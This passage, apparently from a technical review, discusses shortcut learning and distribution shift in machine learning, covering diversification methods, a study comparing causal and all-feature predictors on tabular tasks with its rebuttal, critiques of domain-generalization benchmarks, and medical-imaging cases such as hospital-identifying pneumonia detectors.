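Increasing the number of predictors from two to five didn't improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC with the second-best network. D-BAT scored 57.1 percent with either number. It trains its models in sequence, so none of the three additional models was better than the best of the first two. DivDis scored 49.4 percent with two heads and 48.4 percent with five.

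The best architecture also depends on the unlabeled data. To show this, the researchers divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and used the group as the true label. They also used two artificial labelings, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that ResNet-18 learns easily. They trained on images where both artificial labelings matched the true label. In the unlabeled data, one artificial labeling was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

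| Labeling that is always wrong in the unlabeled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first everywhere. The second model learns the true label only if the shortcut used by the first is always wrong in the unlabeled data. Changing those data can therefore reverse the ranking of the architectures. Benoit and colleagues ran this experiment only with D-BAT and mostly on images, but they expect similar results elsewhere. ACE's lower bound relaxes the requirement on the disagreement rate. The ACE experiments don't show how the choice of architecture affects the results, since Daniels and colleagues used the same network for all their photographs.

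### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most of these tests involve one known shortcut, but real images can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a data set in which both the background and an object next to the car are shortcuts for the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

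The linear example of gradient starvation shows why. If several features each predict the label perfectly, their shares of the margin are proportional to the squares of their scales. Suppose the car's body has a scale of 1, the background 3 and the object 2.

| Feature | Share of the margin | Share after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Car body | 7% | 20% |
| Background | 64% | None |
| Nearby object | 29% | 80% |

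Removing the background makes the model rely somewhat more on the car and much more on the object. If the object later points to the wrong label, the original model is still right because the car and the background together outweigh the object by 71 to 29, but the model without the background is wrong because the object outweighs the car by 80 to 20. Removing one shortcut can therefore make a model less robust to changes in other shortcuts.

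Methods that train only two predictors have a similar risk. One predictor may rely on the background and the other on the nearby object, so neither uses the car.

### When the network has already learned the intended feature

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on data in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. This often matched or outperformed more complicated methods, so the frozen layers must already have contained the intended feature.

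Suppose those layers compute one score for a bird's shape, which is right 90 percent of the time, and another for the background, which is right 95 percent of the time in training. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the label. The original last layer follows the background whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy is 50 percent where backgrounds are random. Retraining that layer on balanced data reduces the background's weight to zero and raises the accuracy to 90 percent without changing the features.

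Retraining requires labeled counterexamples, and a small number may not be enough. Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer on up to 128 labeled target examples from Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, and DivDis did better with only four. But DivDis also used a large unlabeled target set, so the two methods didn't have the same information.

*Learning Useful Representations for Shifting Tasks and Distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) presents a method meant to ensure that useful features are available to be reweighted. Because a single training run may learn only the easiest features, Zhang and Bottou train several networks that differ only in their random seeds, join their internal features into one long list, and fit a new final classifier for the new task. In several experiments, this worked substantially better than a single network of the same total size. The new classifier can give more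 weight to a feature to which every original model gave little weight, which averaging ordinary models cannot do.

Neither retraining the last layer nor joining several networks can recover a feature that no network has learned. LaBonte and Muthukumar's later proof for the XOR problem covers such a case, in which counterexamples are very rare.

### What developers need to use these methods

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabeled data that includes examples where the features predict different labels. For the metal token on chest scans, the developer would need scans from hospitals where the token's position does not indicate the disease. The developer also needs at least a rough idea of how often the features disagree, because each loss works well only over a certain range of disagreement rates.

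These methods also need enough predictors to cover the features that fit the labels. In the four-part collages, DivDis's accuracy on the house number was 75.1 percent with four heads and 66.5 percent with two. The developer usually doesn't know how many such features there are, and Benoit and colleagues found that extra predictors don't necessarily learn new ones.

Finally, to choose among the heads, Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how strongly the heads disagree, request labels for the top few, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. They used 16 labels by default, although one was enough on the images that joined digits to cars and trucks. Labeling random examples is less efficient. If the heads disagree on 10 percent of the target data, 16 random examples contain only 1.6 disagreements on average, and there is a 19 percent chance that they contain none.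 A person who can recognize the intended feature can sometimes choose without any target labels by looking at which part of an image each head uses. Labeling more examples cannot identify a good head if none of them uses the intended feature.

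## Causal predictors against all features on data with natural shifts

Most of the experiments so far used shortcuts that researchers had planted or strengthened. They show what happens when a shortcut fails, but not how often shortcuts fail when a model moves to another region, school or group of patients. Nastl and Hardt studied shifts of this kind in 16 tabular prediction tasks. In every task, predictors using all the available features were at least as accurate as predictors limited to causal features, both in the training domains and in a new one.

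### How they sorted the features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Fourteen come from TableShift (Gardner et al., 2023), a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts. The columns have plain meanings, such as age or level of education, so Nastl and Hardt could sort them with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

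One task is to predict from a US health survey whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. White respondents make up the training domain, and respondents of other races make up the new domain.

| Group | Criterion | Examples from the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
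| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those whose influence is uncertain or may run both ways | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke |

Obesity contributes to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make a person gain weight, so obesity counts only as arguably causal. The strict causal set has 4 of the 25 features, and the arguably causal set has 17.

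This limits what the comparison can test, because the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the data include all the direct causes, and a set without obesity doesn't include them all. The wider set comes closer, but it may also include effects of the disease, such as a change of diet after the diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt describe both sets as approximations of the true causes.

For each set of features, they tried 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several training domains. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

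### All features won or tied in every task

Nastl and Hardt present their accuracies in plots. The last two columns of this table give the approximate range each plot covers, not the scores of particular predictors.

| Task | New domain | Causal / arguably causal / all features | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Respondents who are not white | 4 / 17 / 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
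| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

Accuracy in the new domain covers a range of about 20 percentage points in the income plot but only about one in the diabetes plot. Most respondents don't have diabetes, so a constant predictor that answers "no diabetes" for everyone is right about most of them. With 1.4 million respondents, a gap of a fraction of a point can be statistically clear but matter little in practice. A count of 16 out of 16 gives both tasks the same weight, and it includes ties, since the claim holds only up to the error bars.

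In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the strict causal set did little more than predict the more common label, so the arguably causal set is a fairer comparison for the full set of features. The arguably causal set matched or beat the strict set in all 16 tasks, and the full set matched or beat the arguably causal set.

A developer might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for stability. To check this, Nastl and Hardt measured the shift gap:

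shift gap = accuracy in the new domain − accuracy in the training domains

In seven tasks, predictors with all the features lost significantly less accuracy under the shift than predictors with the strict causal set. The strict set lost less only when the task was to predict death in hospital, where its models predicted that everyone would survive. In 15 tasks, the loss with all features was statistically indistinguishable from the loss with the arguably causal set. Dropping features therefore did almost nothing to make useful predictors more stable.

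### Why adding effects helped

Five tasks included anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely poorly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

A small calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose 13 percent of people have diabetes, and obesity and high blood pressure each multiply the odds by 4, independently. A person known only to have high blood pressure then has a 37 percent chance of having diabetes. The more likely answer is still "no", so this feature alone never changes the prediction. If the person also has obesity, the chance is 71 percent, and the prediction becomes "yes". Blood pressure is useful here only in combination with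 other features.

The result also fits the linear example with a cause and an effect, where the predictor that used both had half the error of the one that used only the cause. Its error remained lower until the noise in the effect tripled. Diabetes presumably raises the risk of high blood pressure in every group in the survey, so there is little reason to expect a change that large.

### Methods that look for causes automatically

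Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that compare environments. On these tasks, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four other methods, including Risk Extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in average error between training domains. None of the five outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. REx's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of standard models trained on one of the causal feature sets in four tasks, and IRM's was in three. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found roughly the same causal features as the experts, or may have predicted poorly.

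The rule for choosing settings may also have hurt these methods' results. The search covered IRM penalties from 0.1 to 100,000 and kept the model that was most accurate in the training domains. If a shortcut raises accuracy there, this rule tends to select a weak penalty, which makes IRM nearly the same as ERM. In Colored MNIST, it would select the color rule over the shape rule. But a developer with no data from the new domain has few alternatives other than holding out one training domain at a time.

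Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from statistical patterns, usually found no causes. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in 1 of the 6 tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. The PC algorithm, which tests whether pairs of variables are independent once others are known, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a version that allows for unmeasured variables, returned causes in 1 of 14.

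Some of the causes the algorithms returned were also implausible. For diabetes, both PC and FCI returned only high blood pressure, which the researchers consider an effect of the disease. For unemployment, PC returned a person's occupation and a measure of recent work, which is more likely a result of unemployment than a cause. In a preliminary run on 1,000 people, another algorithm returned only one cause of unemployment, being born in South Dakota. No set of causes from the three main algorithms predicted better than the researchers' arguably causal set.

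### Did the result depend on the sorting?

Experts can misclassify features, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with altered sets. They removed one feature at a time from the causal set, and separately added one at a time to the arguably causal set. With one exception, no reduced causal set beat the full set of features in the new domain. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set either improved accuracy in the new domain or left it similar. The findings also held for balanced accuracy, which weights each label equally so that a model gains nothing by always predicting the most common label.

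They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. Again, in all but one task, none significantly outperformed the full set. This shows that better subsets aren't common, but it can't rule them out. In the income task, for example, 500 subsets are about 0.006 percent of the roughly 8 million possible.

The exception in both tests was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student at a new school will answer an online question correctly. Accuracy improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is plainly a cause of whether the student succeeds, so in the one case where dropping a feature helped, the dropped feature was a cause. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, and a model could have learned unreliable rules for skills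 that were rare in training.

### Non-causal features that stayed useful

Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal features one at a time to see which ones mattered. Marital status and insurance through an employer helped predict income in New England, and political opinions helped predict who voted in the South. The patient's hospital helped predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

The sepsis case shows that a feature's usefulness depends on the kind of shift. Like the metal token on chest scans, this feature identifies the hospital. But the domains differed in how long patients had been in intensive care, not in where they were treated, and hospitals with high-risk patients presumably had them among both short and long stays. If the new domain had been a new hospital, the same feature would have been useless or harmful.

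In most of the other tasks, the training and test data also come from the same survey or records, with the same questions and definitions, but cover different people. This kind of shift leaves many non-causal links intact. A change in how a feature is recorded could break them, but few of these tasks include such a change.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a theoretical reason for the result. If every domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, and the proportions depend only on the features, the probability of the label given all the features is the same in every domain. The best classifier for one domain is then the best for all. The best strategy is therefore to approximate this probability as closely as possible, and discarding informative features can only make the approximation worse.

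They conclude that the assumptions of causal theory rarely hold in this kind of data, and that advocates of causal methods must now produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed.

### The reply: the causal features were the ones that moved

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reexamined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains.

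Many of the features labeled causal were among those that had changed the most. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. In the public health coverage task, they included age, difficulties with vision and thinking, and personal income, which was arguably causal. Many non-causal features had hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were distorting the relations. In either case, the experiment would not have tested the theory, which assumes a complete and stable set of causes.

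Unmeasured causes are very likely here, because four facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, can't include everything that determines income. But a feature can also look unstable for other reasons. In the earlier example with two correlated causes, each cause had a different coefficient in each environment when tested alone, although the two were stable together. The strength of an effect can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which seem to have improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California.

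Machlanski and colleagues also fault the study for not checking whether features were stable before selecting them. Such a check would need either labels from the new domain, which a developer doesn't have, or a comparison between training domains, which was impossible for half the tasks. It would also change the question, because a procedure that keeps stable features and drops unstable causes selects features for invariance rather than causality.

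### The simulation with the flipped sign

To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. In training, s = 1. Linear regression on all the features beat regression on x alone when s was still 1 in the test data, but did worse when s changed to −1.

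The size of the change needed follows from the equation. Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and B is the variance of b·r. With enough training data, the mean squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B
x alone: 1 + s²B

At s = −1, these are 1 + 4B and 1 + B. Using all the features is better whenever s is above one half, whatever B is. So dropping the non-causal features helps only if they lose more than half their original strength, though they don't have to reverse.

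However, the "non-causal" features appear in the equation that generates y. On the usual reading of such an equation, they are causes of y, and changing s changes the mechanism behind y, which the theory of causal predictors assumes is fixed. On this reading, the simulation shows the benefit of dropping causes whose effects are unstable. A faithful version would generate r from y, as in the earlier example with an effect X₂. In that example, the cause alone also predicted better when the link reversed, with an error of 1 against 3.5, so the conclusion holds despite the flawed set-up.

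Nastl and Hardt's simulations support the same conclusion. Causal features outperformed the full feature set only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features and nothing else.

### What survives of each side's case

Nastl and Hardt's practical result still holds. On 16 real data sets, neither expert knowledge about causes nor automated methods helped in choosing a better set of features. The reply does not dispute the reported accuracies or offer a real data set where causal selection performs better.

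Machlanski and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence about complete sets of causes under large shifts, because the tasks had neither. They also point out that even a true cause may predict badly if the data record it with a lot of noise. For example, the diabetes survey records past smoking only as whether a person has ever smoked 100 cigarettes.

The reply's explanation of the results is plausible but rests on three tasks chosen for their large gaps, so it can't establish that non-causal features were equally stable in the other 13. The two papers also agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both say that stable non-causal features are worth using and that causal features do better only under strong shifts.

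### The same pattern in images

Researchers working with images had found this result earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods meant to generalize to new domains, with seven data sets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing hyperparameters. Their careful implementation of ERM matched or beat the best published results across all the data sets.

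Earlier papers had used different networks, data and selection rules, so their reported gains could have come from any of these differences. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If researchers pick settings by their accuracy in the test domain, a method with more settings has more chances to find one that scores well there.

Later comparisons mostly found the same. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that most methods perform about as well as ERM on WILDS, a collection of data sets with natural shifts. Its causally motivated method beat ERM on almost all the data sets and the previous best method on three of four. This is evidence for a causal method on real data, but it comes from the method's developers, and the gains of earlier methods often disappeared in independent tests.

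Other researchers questioned the tests themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual pretraining on labeled images with training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains instead of one. A pretrained network may already have learned what the test domain requires, which would hide differences between methods. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They conclude that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance, and advise developers to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

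The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods had poor accuracy on a Colored MNIST domain in which color usually indicated the wrong label. Adding another training domain in which color was misleading in the same way brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to accuracy on the typical one, while adding a domain where color still indicated the right label left a large gap. A well-chosen training domain can therefore reduce this gap, which is what special training objectives are meant to do.

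### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted (OOD) data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, implies that the way to improve OOD accuracy is to improve accuracy on familiar data, which is what ERM does.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is flawed if accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data. If a shortcut mattered, relying on it would raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data, so the two should not rise together.

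In Colored MNIST, for example, shape predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time across the two training environments, and color 85 percent. Suppose several models use color on a random subset of the images and shape on the rest, with the size of the subset varying by model. Their accuracy in a new environment depends on how often color predicts the label correctly there.

| Share of images on which the model follows color | Training accuracy | New accuracy if color is right 80% of the time | If 60% | If 10% |
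|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

In the first new environment, relying on color still helps, and the accuracies rise together. A method that removed color completely would score 75 percent, against 80 percent for a model that always used it, so a method that did exactly what its designers intended would look like a failure on a benchmark like this. In the other two environments, the line slopes downward and removing color helps.

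For this to happen, color only has to become less accurate than shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a more general condition, which is that a benchmark reliably tests causal representations if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new data or their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The paper shows that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

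The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on shortcuts, and audits leading OOD data sets. Most still have accuracy on the line, and the paper lists the few that are suitable. It recommends building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticizes the assumption that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

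### How much the benchmark argument proves

If most benchmarks contain no harmful shift in the shortcuts, ERM's success on them is little evidence of whether a method can remove shortcuts. The same objection applies to Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Non-causal features stayed useful in the new domains, so no method could have gained much by removing them.

But the argument doesn't show that developers should remove shortcuts more often. It defines a suitable benchmark as one where shortcuts do harm, so a method that removes them is bound to score well there. The test can rank methods for developers who already expect a harmful shift, but it doesn't measure how likely such a shift is. If anything, the audit suggests that harmful shifts seldom appear in data researchers collected from different places and times, although benchmark data are not a random sample of the conditions in which models are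 deployed.

A rising line is also an imperfect sign that a benchmark is harmless. The models in the table differ only in how much they use color, but real models also differ in skill. Suppose two models use color on half the images and shape on the rest, and color is right 60 percent of the time in the new environment. One model identifies shapes correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. Their accuracies are 72.5 and 80 percent in training, and 60 and 67.5 percent in the new environment. The line rises, but the second model would reach 75 percent in the new environment if it ignored color.

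Averages can hide harm in a similar way. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for examples on which the usual pattern fails. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, where models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. For instance, if a ten-point gain in ordinary accuracy comes with a two-point drop on 60 percent of the new examples and a ten-point gain on the rest, overall OOD accuracy still rises by 2.8 points. Such a search can pick up chance patterns, but the examples in the subsets resembled one another in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

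A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that shortcuts are the cause, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

The size of the shift probably explains much of the disagreement. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) orders the possible relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by shift size. For small shifts, such as from ImageNet to a new test set collected in the same way, the two accuracies rise together. Larger shifts break the link between more features and the label, and weaken the correlation. Under extreme shifts, most of the features that predicted well in training are misleading, and it is very hard to learn any that still work.

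### Real data on which causal methods may win

Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on two image data sets. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals, and the task in Spurious PACS is to tell urban from non-urban examples. With images, however, a method has to learn its own features from the pixels, so success there wouldn't show that a developer with a table of data should keep only the columns that experts call causes.

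The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) reports that the medical researchers Lemmon and colleagues chose predictors from the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. According to the review, this helps models generalize because it leaves fewer variables, and fewer that vary between settings. But a Markov blanket includes the outcome's effects as well as its causes. The review describes a 2020 proposal by Piccininni as the same strategy, although that proposal keeps only the causes. An advantage for the Markov blanket would therefore support using knowledge of the causal graph to choose features, including effects such as symptoms, which a strict causal predictor leaves out.

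## Cases from medical prediction

Moving a model to a new hospital can change the scanners, the mix of patients and the way doctors record a diagnosis, all at once. This shift is harsher than most in the tabular benchmarks, where the diabetes and hospital tasks mainly changed which people were in the data. Several studies have traced what happens to shortcuts in medical models under such shifts.

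Most of them measure performance by AUC (AUROC), here the chance that a sick patient ranks above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5.

### Pneumonia detectors that identified the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the metal token on chest X-rays while testing whether pneumonia detectors work at new hospitals. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent from the NIH and 1.0 percent from Indiana. The table gives the detectors' AUCs.

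| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test data, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. Knowing which hospital a scan came from doesn't help to rank patients within one hospital, but it helps a great deal in the combined data, because 91 percent of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of the scans without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

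The shortcut's clearest effect was to inflate the internal test AUC, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana exaggerates the harm. The combined model still had the highest AUC of the three there, but the ranking is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia.

To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five data sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5 percent, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

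| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the rates made the hospital useless as a predictor. The balanced model had the lowest AUC on the training hospitals and the highest in Indiana, so removing the shortcut appears to have helped at the new site, though the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap. Balancing can also hurt performance if it means discarding data. The earlier model, trained on all the unbalanced scans, scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the balanced model. This isn't a fair test of balancing, because the earlier model had far more pneumonia cases to learn from, but it suggests that losing data can hurt performance more than the shortcut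 does.

Covering the token would not have hidden which hospital a scan came from. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem, because departments can differ too. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable scans came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on the test set. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent in the inpatient wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department.

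Testing a model at a new hospital would not expose some misleading features. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can detect the tube instead of the collapse. The link between the tube and the collapse may hold at every hospital, but the model could miss emergency department patients who have no tube yet. Invariance across hospitals is not enough if users need the diagnosis before treatment.

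### COVID-19 detectors and image markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another, so the label was completely correlated with anything that distinguished the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The models trained on these images lost half of their predictive performance on data from hospitals in Spain.

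The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, as well as the image edges. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only about four raised the odds for the negative image more.

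Other explanations fitted less well. Simpler models had the same drop in performance, so excess capacity wasn't the cause. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

Training on the Spanish data didn't solve the problem; these models also did well internally and poorly elsewhere. The positive and negative scans came from the same region, but from separate collections made at different times. DeGrave and colleagues edited the images given to finished models and didn't retrain the models on images without the markers, so we can't tell from their experiments how much accuracy retraining would have restored at a new hospital.

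They also warn that the external tests were probably too lenient. The patient's position differed between positive and negative scans in a similar way in both data sets, and networks could identify a patient's sex at new hospitals too. Some of the models' performance on the external tests may therefore have come from shortcuts that still worked there. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

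### Knee X-rays and diet

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague at Dartmouth Health chose a prediction task with no plausible medical basis. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays and trained networks to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

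Diet presumably doesn't show in a knee, but it can vary with the clinic a patient visits, and the clinic and its equipment leave traces in the image. The researchers tried to remove such differences. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as only marginally successful, because the models picked up other patterns they hadn't used before. The same substitution occurred with the background and the nearby object in UrbanCars, but in the knee study nobody had a list of the remaining shortcuts.

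The same networks could also identify the year an X-ray was taken. Health Imaging reports the researchers' caution that a network's ability to learn such a variable doesn't prove that it uses the variable when trained for another task. The case shows how readily a network learns shortcuts and how hard they are to remove. The published accounts give no results from another hospital, so the case can't show how much these shortcuts reduce a model's performance at a new hospital.

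### Demographic shortcuts across hospitals

In the most systematic of these studies, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how models perform in new locations after developers remove a shortcut. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart, and four demographic attributes: age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. The researchers used ERM and five methods meant to reduce shortcuts or improve generalization. They then tested the models on X-ray collections from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States.

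The researchers tested whether a model's internal features contained demographic information by freezing those features and training a new final layer to predict an attribute such as age. Every disease model they examined had substantial demographic information in its features. The researchers also measured the fairness gap, which for a disease is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that the model misses. Models whose features revealed more about an attribute generally had larger gaps. For recognizing healthy scans, where the gap is the difference in the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy, the correlation was 0.82 for age.

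On the Boston data, ERM missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the methods that remove shortcuts nearly closed this gap with a similar AUC. But for recognizing healthy scans, the fairer models had larger calibration gaps, meaning larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

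Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC at other hospitals, in keeping with accuracy on the line, but fairness in Boston was a much poorer guide to fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

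One rule for choosing a model did carry over to new hospitals, where the models whose features contained the least demographic information were often the fairest. This is some evidence that removing the shortcut helps, although Yang and colleagues compared finished models that may have differed in other ways.

A fairness gap can also open without any change in the model's use of a shortcut. One model trained in California had almost no gap between the sexes there. The Boston scans were harder for it, especially those of women, and its rate of calling sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

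Whether age is a shortcut is also debatable. *RoentMod* notes that enlarged hearts are more common in older adults. Aging plausibly contributes to the condition, in which case a causal predictor would keep age. A developer who wants equal error rates might still remove it, since a feature can improve robustness at the expense of fairness, or the reverse.

The contents of a model's features matter more in foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. *ShortKit-ML* points out that a shortcut in a foundation model's features can spread to every task built on them. But here too, finding demographic information in the features shows only that a later model could use it.

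### Heart-disease models that transferred well

A model that relies on many features can still work at a new hospital. Puli's (2024) New York University thesis, *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, describes models called DeepCat that estimate when a patient will develop coronary heart disease. The research team trained them separately on the records of two hospital systems, Columbia and NYU Langone, each with more than a million patients. The models could use hundreds of diagnosis codes as well as drugs, laboratory results and demographics. The team compared them with three established risk scores based on a few carefully chosen risk factors.

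The table gives each model's concordance, which is the probability that it correctly orders two patients by when they develop the disease.

| Model | Tested at Columbia | Tested at NYU Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham Risk Score | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| PREVENT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DeepCat trained at Columbia | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepCat trained at NYU Langone | 0.81 | 0.84 |

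Both DeepCat models lost some accuracy when transferred between hospitals, but they still beat every risk score. They also did so at both hospitals when the team counted only heart attacks.

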